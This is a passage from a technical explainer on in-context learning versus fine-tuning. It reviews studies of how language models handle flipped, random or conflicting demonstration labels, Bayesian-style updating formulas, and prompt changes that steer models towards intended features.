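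Learning from the prompt also did much better than fine-tuning on simple syllogisms. On a larger set of facts about 110 categories with nonsense names, its advantage was moderate overall and minimal for categories with only one fact in the documents. Fine-tuning got some reversals right on this set, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer.

There were exceptions. On some questions, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the larger model considerably worse at using the sentences in its prompt.

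Lampinen and colleagues used the advantage of in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as learning from the prompt, and often better. The original documents already implied all the added text, so fine-tuning on them alone had failed to extract information they contained.

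Unlike the film and restaurant prompt, these tests have a right answer that the documents determine, and they measure whether the model can reach it. They show that the two methods generalise differently, but not that the methods would lead the model to use different features when two fit equally well.

### Studies that found the opposite

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) is a closer match to feature bias. It covers natural language inference and ranks the two methods in the opposite order. The researchers noted that earlier comparisons had often set a very large model with demonstrations, such as GPT-3, against a much smaller fine-tuned one. They used the same OPT models for both methods, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and sixteen examples for each. The models learned from ordinary sentence pairs and were then tested on HANS,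 where relying on shared words leads to errors.

The table shows how many percentage points ahead fine-tuning was on HANS for the larger models. MNLI and RTE are the datasets the sixteen examples came from.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning did clearly better than in-context learning at the two middle model sizes and about equally well at the largest. But most of the models given MNLI demonstrations in the prompt scored close to what always giving the more common answer would score. The table is therefore better evidence of whether OPT models could do the task from sixteen demonstrations than of which features they tended to use. Larger and newer models are much better at learning from a prompt, so the ranking may not hold for them.

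In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to avoid differences in prior knowledge. Each language consisted of strings of symbols that followed a set of grammar rules. A model passed the test if it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. They compared 18 base models of up to 13 billion parameters and chose the best number of training passes for each fine-tuned model.

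After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model distinguished correct strings from incorrect ones almost perfectly. In-context learning varied much more between models and did worst with symbols that were rare in pretraining. On related languages with one to five changed rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. On natural language inference, by contrast, fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

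Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the same strings are hard to predict under in-context learning and fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. With few examples, predictions under both methods probably still reflect the original model's biases. The predictions diverge as the model learns the language under each method. The correlation compares only how predictable the strings are, so it can't identify which rule the model has learned under either method.

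Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how well they fine-tuned their models. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024), for instance, found that learning from the prompt was better on tasks with implicit patterns, even when fine-tuning had more data. Ghosh and colleagues object that the paper fine-tuned with only one pass over the data. The tasks also differ. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could draw new conclusions from facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether they could recognise more strings of the same kind. Learning from the prompt could be better for the first task and fine-tuning for the second.

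### Which route to choose

A handful of examples usually works better in the prompt than as fine-tuning data. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three demonstrations in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Adding more demonstrations improved performance at first, but performance later declined and dropped sharply beyond 900. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

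The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning varies widely. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), fine-tuning was often ahead with as few as 10 to 100 examples. The study also combined the two methods by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained demonstrations. The combination matched or beat the better of the two methods throughout, so it is a sensible default for anyone who can fine-tune.

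For small datasets, putting the examples in the prompt takes less computation than fine-tuning. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) explains that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the computation for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the data. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly quadruples the computation for a long prompt but doubles it for fine-tuning. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when a fixed task has many queries, because the model doesn't have to process the examples again for each one.

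*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) adds a theoretical limit. If all the examples fit into the prompt and the model retains them, fine-tuning can outperform prompting only by as much as the model loses by not fully using those examples. A large advantage for fine-tuning, as in the OPT results, is then a sign that the model uses its demonstrations poorly. When the examples don't all fit, fine-tuning can do better because it has access to more information. Prompting can do better if the add-on weights are too small to store what the examples contain.

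The evidence favours putting facts in the prompt, or fine-tuning on them together with their consequences, when a model must combine or reverse those facts. It favours fine-tuning for a stable task with hundreds of consistent examples, particularly if the inputs contain unusual symbols. When the examples fit more than one pattern, neither method ensures that the model learns the intended one, so a fine-tuned model needs a separate test with examples that distinguish between the patterns.

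## When demonstrations contradict what the model already knows

In most of the tests so far, the demonstrations left at least two rules open, so the model's prior could decide between them. Demonstrations that contradict the prior show how strong it is. Suppose that a prompt labels every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", as in this invented example:

```
Review: A superb lead and a clever script.   Sentiment: negative
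Review: The plot made no sense at all.       Sentiment: positive
Review: I laughed from start to finish.      Sentiment:
```

A model that relies on the usual meaning of the label words answers "positive", and one that follows the demonstrations answers "negative". The prior is stronger when it takes more flipped labels to change the answer.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways demonstrations can help a model, called task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the label words, then applies what it learned in training. The labels don't have to be correct for this, because film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" already suggest sentiment analysis. In task learning, the model uses the input-label pairs to work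 out how inputs map to labels.

To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues compared correct labels with two alternatives. In one, they drew labels at random from the usual label words, so the model could rely only on task recognition. In the other, they replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, so the model had to use task learning. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

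With random labels, even the smallest models did better than chance. The smallest GPT-3 was about 10 percentage points above chance after eight demonstrations. But accuracy hardly rose with model size or more demonstrations. With numbers as labels, extra demonstrations helped large models a lot but small models only a little. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the correct words. The improvement was slower on natural language inference than on sentiment.

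Arbitrary labels don't fully isolate task learning. A model that sees reviews labelled 0 and 1 may recognise sentiment analysis and then only have to learn which number means "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks like task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Flipped labels are a stricter test, because a model that relies on recognising the task will give the wrong answer.

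The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Do the labels matter at all?

An earlier experiment had suggested that models make little use of which label is paired with which input. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the labels of sixteen demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

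Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered most of the models' scores by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the input. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

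However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from labels. With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so on average the demonstrations support the usual mapping as often as its opposite. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior would stay close to it, and so would a model that ignored the labels. Making every label wrong is more informative. When Min and colleagues did this, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no demonstrations.

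Averaging over datasets also hid large differences. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct labels

The slope β₁ averaged about 0.31 over 17 datasets, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower performance by about 31 points. The slope was above 0.8 on a hate speech dataset. On some others it was close to zero, but these were mostly tasks on which the models did little better than chance even with correct labels. Including such tasks in an average makes labels seem less important than they are where in-context learning works. Calibration reduced the sensitivity to wrong labels and generally improved accuracy, so part of the drop may have come from a shift towards one label.

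Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that Llama and Falcon models assigned to answers on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. When a model could do the task, random labels in the demonstrations almost always lowered the probability it assigned to the correct answer, even when accuracy barely changed. With Llama 2 70B, this happened on all nine tasks.

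Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues could have missed the effect: Min's team did not measure probabilities, they used at most sixteen demonstrations, only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of their tasks may have been too hard for the models.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the researchers and had each model identify who wrote each one. All but one model did better than chance. A model may recognise authorship identification as a kind of task, but it can learn how these two people write only from the labelled messages.

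### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 32 demonstrations, 16 per class, so that the flipped label words contradicted their usual meaning. They scored the answers against the original labels. A score below 50% therefore means that a model followed the flipped labels more often than the original labels.

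With all labels flipped, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002's average score across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the flipped labels on 77.5% of the test items. Scores for Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size.

Wei and colleagues' definition of "small" weakens this conclusion. They count all the GPT-3 models as small, including the one with 175 billion parameters, because their accuracy fell only to about chance. They also did not know the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison among PaLM models is better evidence, because those models had the same training data and differed only in size, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

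Instruction tuning helped PaLM models learn new label words but made them less able to reverse the meaning of familiar ones. With the made-up labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest instruction-tuned PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than its base version. With flipped labels, no instruction-tuned PaLM fell clearly below chance. Not all instruction tuning has this effect on flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 followed them readily. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

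*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with sixteen demonstrations on base and chat models, and again the larger ones changed their answers more easily. The paper treats the flipped labels as noise, as they would be if a user had mislabelled some examples, and in that case a model that sticks to its prior does better.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claims that small models ignore flipped labels and that large ones override their prior. In their tests, models with as few as 7 billion parameters learned to predict flipped labels better than chance on tasks they could otherwise do. But even the largest models remained less certain about flipped labels than about the usual ones, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Models learned the neutral labels "A" and "B" equally easily whichever class each stood for, more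 slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones. Telling a model that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference after many demonstrations.

They conclude that demonstrations can never overcome the effect of what a model learned in pretraining. The evidence for "never" is limited, because the prompts could hold only so many examples, and a curve that is rising very slowly looks flat over a short range. A model can also be less certain than usual and still give the flipped label nearly every time.

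### Eight demonstrations or hundreds

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn flipped labels from a few demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for eight models on eight tasks. But this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. These always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

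The share of answers that match each label is more informative. The table gives these percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Original label, no demonstrations | Original label, eight flipped demonstrations | Flipped label, eight flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Hate speech | 66.4 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
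| Duplicate questions | 40.6 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| News topics | 76.0 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On film reviews, eight demonstrations removed the model's preference for the original labels without creating a clear preference for the flipped ones. As with h-accuracy, a result near 50% could also come from a model that always gives the same label. On duplicate questions, the model did better on the original task after seeing only wrong labels, which is consistent with task recognition.

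Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5–10 points after one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 after eight, and it was still falling when the experiment stopped. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which supports the usual meaning of the labels. Eight demonstrations were too few to reverse the labels under that instruction, but small models may still be able to learn flipped labels.

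Many-shot prompts contain dozens or hundreds of demonstrations and often help on ordinary tasks. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), the best number of demonstrations raised the performance of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 17% on average compared with none. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used flipped sentiment labels to test whether long prompts can also override a model's prior. According to Krishna Kumar, their results show that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples.

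In a later experiment on the same task, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated, so that each stood for a different class. The model did come to use the rotated labels, although it needed many more demonstrations than for the other behaviours they studied. An eight-billion-parameter model can therefore learn at least one flipped task if the prompt is long enough.

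### Architectures other than transformers

Transformers use attention to access every earlier word in the prompt, whereas state-space models such as Mamba compress that text into a fixed-size state. Hybrid models combine the two. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven models across these three types, each with about a billion parameters, on 16 datasets. The study flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test set, so a higher score meant that a model followed the flipped labels more often.

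Flipped demonstrations raised every model's score against the flipped labels, and the transformers gained most as the number of demonstrations rose. But a model can improve on this measure and still prefer the original labels. For example, a model that labels 80% of reviews correctly without demonstrations scores 20% against flipped labels. If demonstrations raise that score to 40%, the model still gives the original label for 60% of reviews.

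The result does show that very small models respond to flipped labels, and that the response doesn't depend on attention. Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones. Flipped labels reveal learning that correct labels can hide, since a model may gain little from correct demonstrations if it already knows the answer.

### Prior odds plus accumulating evidence

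Bigelow and colleagues describe the change from one mapping to the other with a single formula. Consider a target behaviour, such as using flipped labels, and the model's default behaviour. After N demonstrations of the target, the log-odds in its favour are

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly the evidence from each additional demonstration shrinks. If α is 0, every demonstration adds the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples with a constant error rate. If α is between 0 and 1, each demonstration adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues based this discount on earlier findings that language models' prediction error falls as a power of context length, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same discount for evidence gathered over training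 steps.

Suppose that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the log-odds are −6 + √N. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

| Flipped demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |

The probability follows an S-curve. The first nine demonstrations raise it by less than 5 points, while going from 25 to 49 raises it by 46. An experimenter who stopped at nine would conclude that the model can't learn flipped labels. At 32, where Wei and colleagues stopped, the model is close to chance, at 42%, similar to what they saw in GPT-3.

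The two behaviours are equally likely when the evidence cancels the prior:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example, this gives 6² = 36 demonstrations. Prior log-odds of −12 would require 144, so doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the number required. Without the discount, 6 and 12 demonstrations would be enough. A moderate difference in prior between two models can therefore look like a difference in kind in an experiment with a fixed number of demonstrations.

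Most of the evidence for the formula comes from questions about personality. Each demonstration answers "Is the following statement something you would say?" as a particular persona would, for example a narcissistic one. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 demonstrations. They also varied the prior through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Steering moved the S-curve to the left or right, as the formula predicts for a change in b. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the results for similar Qwen and Gemma models were almost the same. On flipped sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96.

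Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit, but the fit had already used every number of demonstrations. These correlations therefore don't show that ten demonstrations are enough to predict what a model will do after a hundred. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right, since it requires only that predictions and observations rise and fall together.

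The observed values are also averages over 100 prompts. If the model switched abruptly on every prompt, but after a different number of demonstrations each time, the average would still be a smooth curve. Applying the formula to a single prompt would need a separate test.

The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also followed the formula on the persona questions, with a correlation of 0.98, and began to adopt the personas after only a few demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues report no flipped-label result for the 70-billion-parameter model.

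### Whether each example counts equally

Researchers can use coin flips to compare a model's updating with an exact Bayesian calculation. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to continue sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words hardly changed the base models' predictions, which stayed at roughly 60–80% heads. Instruction-tuned models responded somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was close to 0% or 100%.

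Examples worked better than descriptions. Listing three earlier flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 flips did not remove all of the error. Larger models in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) did no better than smaller ones and often did slightly worse, so size doesn't help with every kind of evidence that contradicts a prior.

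Gupta and colleagues then used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. An ordinary Bayesian learner who assumes a fixed coin keeps a running count of heads and tails, starting from counts that represent the prior. The models' predictions changed faster than that, so the researchers added a discount factor d:

new count = d × old count + 1 for the side that came up, or + 0 for the other side

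The predicted chance of heads is the count for heads divided by the total. If d is 1, every flip counts equally. If d is smaller, the total weight of all past flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − d), so the model behaves as if it used only about that many flips. The table gives the best-fitting values for three pairs of models.

| Model | d, base | Flips remembered | d, instruction-tuned | Flips remembered |
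|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. That is hard to reconcile with a memory of two flips, which is far too short to estimate the bias of a fixed coin. But the coin in this sequence changed, so forgetting old flips was partly right. Repeating the fit with a fixed coin would show how much of the discount remains. Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction tuning generally shortens the memory, but in one of these three pairs the memory became longer.

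Kossen and colleagues found a similar preference for recent evidence in text classification. They gave models a block of N demonstrations with the usual labels and a block of N with flipped labels, in either order. Although the models saw equal evidence for each mapping, they favoured the one that came last. This differs from the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues described, in which a model repeats the last label, because here the model applies the more recent rule.

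Both kinds of discount predict a complete switch if every demonstration supports the new behaviour, as in the persona experiments. In the coin-flip rule, each new flip also shrinks the counts that represent the prior, so a smaller d makes the prior fade faster. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the prior keeps its full weight, but the growing evidence eventually outweighs it. The levelling-off that Kossen and colleagues saw would fit a rule that discounts the demonstrations but not the prior. The total evidence would then have a limit, so no number of demonstrations could overcome a strong enough prior. Testing flipped labels with thousands of demonstrations would help to show whether such a limit exists.

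### One wrong example among eight

When only some of the demonstrations are wrong, they conflict with one another rather than with the model's prior. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied this with tasks on which models do no better than chance without demonstrations. In one task, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. With invented numbers, a prompt might look like this:

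```
5 ? 3 = 8
2 ? 7 = 9
4 ? 6 = 24
1 ? 8 = 9
3 ? 6 =
```

Three examples fit addition and one fits multiplication, so 9, the sum, is a better answer than 18, the product. In the other task, the models learned invented words for familiar things.

In tests of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when only one of eight demonstrations was corrupted. When the corrupted demonstration turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. The models were therefore applying the corrupted demonstration's rule, not just becoming less accurate.

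One wrong example would hardly affect a Bayesian learner that allows for errors. With equal priors and an error rate of one in ten, seven examples of addition and one of multiplication give odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favour of addition. The models may have been affected more partly because they weight examples unequally, since the damage depended on the wrong example's position. With a discount factor below 0.5, the last example outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and four of the eight models that Gupta and colleagues tested had a factor that low on coin flips. Liu's prompts are a more extreme case, since one differently labelled example mattered only in the last position.

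To find the cause inside the models, Jiao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. These could detect both the correct and the wrong operation from the early and middle layers onwards, but the model's prediction formed only in the late layers. Switching off five to ten attention heads especially sensitive to the wrong example gave a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 11%, while switching off random heads reduced accuracy. But in Qwen3-4B the improvement never exceeded 2%, so these heads explain little of that model's errors.

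### Current models

No one seems to have published a flipped-label test of the leading models of 2026. The largest models in the studies above date from 2022 and 2023, and the newer models are mostly small open ones.

The closest recent results suggest that models still struggle when demonstrations contradict their prior. In a navigation task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, the model had to decide whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with demonstrations.

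Filbry and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning violated Bayes' rule across model families, in both older and newer models. As evidence accumulated, the probability these models gave to the true hypothesis fell more than 30 percentage points behind that of an ideal Bayesian learner.

Reasoning could make flipped labels much easier to follow, because a model can first write down that the labels are reversed and then apply that rule to the query. Most of the experiments above took the answer directly from the probabilities of the label words, so the 2023 results may underestimate how easily a current reasoning model can follow flipped labels.

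## Getting the model to use the intended feature

Suppose a user wants to sort reviews by topic, with 1 for films and 0 for restaurants, but writes the underspecified film and restaurant prompt. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 will sort most new reviews by sentiment instead. Si and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt that might correct this. If none of them works, the remaining option is to train the model further.

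### Four changes to one prompt

The simplest change is to replace "1" and "0" with words that name the classes:

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb lead.        Source? film
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter rude.     Source? restaurant
Input: The best pasta I have eaten in years.      Source?
```

An instruction goes before the demonstrations and leaves the labels unchanged:

```
Decide whether each review is about a film or a restaurant.
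Answer "1" for a film and "0" for a restaurant.
```

An explanation goes between each input and its label, so that the model writes one for the query before answering. Si and colleagues used one fixed sentence for each value of a feature:

```
Input: A gripping film with a superb lead.
The review is about a film. Therefore, the answer is 1.
```

The last change replaces some of the demonstrations with disambiguating examples. Si and colleagues replaced eight of the sixteen:

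```
Input: A dull film with a wooden lead.            Label: 1
Input: The soup was hot and the waiter charming.  Label: 0
```

All four changes made the instruction-tuned model follow topic more often. It did so on 7.6% of the disambiguating reviews at first, on 73.6% with explanations, and on about 99% with each of the other three changes. The base model rose from 43.9% to at least 99% with label words or disambiguating examples, but fell to 22.4% with the instruction.

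The next table averages over features and datasets. The first row gives h-accuracy for the intended feature in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. "Standard" means the intended feature was the dataset's own label, and "alternative" means it was the rival feature. The standard columns leave out the reviews because both models already followed sentiment there.

| Change to the prompt | Base, standard | Tuned, standard | Base, alternative | Tuned, alternative |
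|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model. Tamkin and colleagues saw the same contrast between base and instruction-tuned models on AmbiBench. When the instruction named the relevant feature, the two largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 models came close to human accuracy, while the base model of the same size did poorly.

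### Why label words worked for genre but not for length

Results vary widely between features, which the averages don't show. This table gives the instruction-tuned model's h-accuracy for the alternative feature when Si and colleagues steered the model towards it, along with the label words they used.

| Intended feature | Label words used | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
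|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: topic | movie / other | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Reviews: length | short / long | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Reviews: capitals | yes / no | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Reviews: final punctuation | other / period | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| MultiNLI: genre | government / fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI: length | yes / no | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
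| MultiNLI: word overlap | yes / no | 39.2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| BoolQ: question word | be / do | 20.3 | 99.9 | 16.5 | 60.6 | 31.1 |
| BoolQ: length | long / short | 25.4 | 64.0 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 37.9 |

On MultiNLI, label words raised the use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, but the use of length fell from 27.3% to 22.8%. Si and colleagues conclude that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap.

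The choice of label words could also explain the contrast. The genre labels were "government" and "fiction", which fit only genre. The length labels were "yes" and "no" after the question "Shorter?", but these are also natural answers to whether one sentence follows from another, so a model that ignored the question could go on judging entailment. In the reviews and BoolQ, where the label words named the lengths directly, they were the most effective change for length. Repeating the MultiNLI test with "shorter" and "longer" as labels would show how much of the contrast comes from the feature rather than the words.

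Some of the instructions were also confusing. The review-length instruction asked the model to predict whether a review was longer than 40 words, then told it to answer "1" for shorter ones. A clearer instruction might have raised the score above 18.9%.

Several of the scores for explanations are close to 50%, so they may reflect label bias. In the base model, three of them were within 0.2 points of 50%. The rise from 0.9% to 49.5% for punctuation therefore shows that the model stopped following sentiment, but not that it started using punctuation. Reasoning steps were also unreliable on the disambiguating sentences in the grammar tests.

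### Why words can beat evidence, and a strong prior can resist both

Disambiguating examples give the model evidence against the unwanted rule without specifying the intended one. Eight reviews whose labels contradict their sentiment may still fit rules about topic, vocabulary or length, and the model has to find the intended rule among them. Label words and instructions indicate the intended rule directly. Si and colleagues also suggest task recognition as an explanation, and it would have the same effect.

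Label words may also affect the model's choice without the demonstrations. The word "is" in a question is obviously related to the label "be", so a model could choose "be" without learning anything from the examples. Running the prompt with only the label words and the query would reveal this.

The instruction-tuned model kept following sentiment in reviews despite strong evidence for final punctuation. When eight of the sixteen examples are disambiguating, sentiment matches only half of the labels, which is no better than chance. For a Bayesian learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong, those eight examples shift the odds towards punctuation by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. The tuned model still followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews. Either its prior for sentiment was extremely strong, or it gave the examples much less weight than Bayes' rule would, or it could not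 use punctuation in this way. The base model followed punctuation more often, on 26.9% of the reviews. When the intended feature was length, the base model followed it 64.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the tuned model.

Percentages can make a strong prior look more resistant than it is. The instruction raised punctuation's share of answers from 0.9% to about 15%, a log-odds shift from −4.7 to −1.7. If the model had started at 30%, the same shift of 3 would have taken it to about 90%. This comparison is rough because it treats a share of answers as a probability. Disambiguating examples shifted the log-odds for punctuation by only 0.8, so they had little effect on either scale.

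The log-odds scale also suggests combining the methods. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, activation steering adds a shift s to the prior log-odds b. They used this to predict how many demonstrations the model would need to switch to the target behaviour, and the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.97. In the earlier invented example, a shift of 3 would reduce the number from 36 to 9. If an instruction acts on the prior as steering does, adding one could make most of the demonstrations unnecessary, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test instructions in this way.

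### Demonstrations that identify the rule

There is also a theoretical reason to combine instructions with examples. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that, under certain assumptions, a fixed instruction contributes a fixed amount of evidence, even when the prompt repeats it before every example, while the evidence from informative demonstrations grows with their number. Enough consistent examples can therefore outweigh a misleading instruction.

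The rate of growth depends on how well the demonstrations separate the possible rules. This October 2026 paper compares ambiguous and identifying demonstrations in detail on sports and company founders. The table shows percentage accuracy for ambiguous demonstrations before the slash and for identifying ones after it.

| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3 30B | 12.2 / 17.6 | 15.1 / 41.0 | 16.4 / 55.9 |
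| Sports, Qwen3 235B | 26.5 / 42.1 | 26.7 / 54.2 | 20.2 / 60.2 |
| People, Qwen3 30B | 73.5 / 90.8 | 77.5 / 95.0 | 82.0 / 99.0 |
| People, Qwen3 235B | 71.3 / 94.0 | 70.8 / 93.1 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

On sports, the advantage of identifying demonstrations grew with their number, from 5 to 40 points in the smaller model. On people, it was 17 to 23 points after two demonstrations and did not grow. The researchers drew each kind of demonstration from a pool of only ten pairs, so any two prompts with eight demonstrations of the same kind had at least six in common. Their repeated runs therefore provide little evidence about how other ambiguous or identifying demonstrations would do.

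A second experiment avoids this problem by using arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The model has to infer whether the rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication. The pair (0, 0) is ambiguous because it gives 0 under all three rules, while 242 of the 289 possible pairs identify the rule by giving three different answers. The answer is wrong in 5% of the examples. On average, each identifying example adds 5.4 to the log-odds of addition over either other rule, which multiplies the odds by more than 200, and each ambiguous example adds nothing.

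Tong and colleagues trained small Transformers on these tasks. When a quarter of the demonstrations were identifying, the models' error in inferring the task fell from 66% after one example to 45% after eight and 5% after 64. When all of them were identifying, the error fell from 50% to 6% and then 0.3% after the same numbers of examples. An ideal learner would have an error of 4% after one identifying example, and the Transformers needed more than eight to reach that level.

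They also tested misleading notation on the larger Qwen3 model. The demonstrations gave sums as outputs but put the wrong sign between the numbers. When the sign was always ×, the model's probability for the correct answer fluctuated at first, then settled as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When the sign varied among ×, / and −, the probability kept fluctuating. Misleading notation therefore does less harm if the prompt uses it consistently.

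### Choosing examples that separate the rivals

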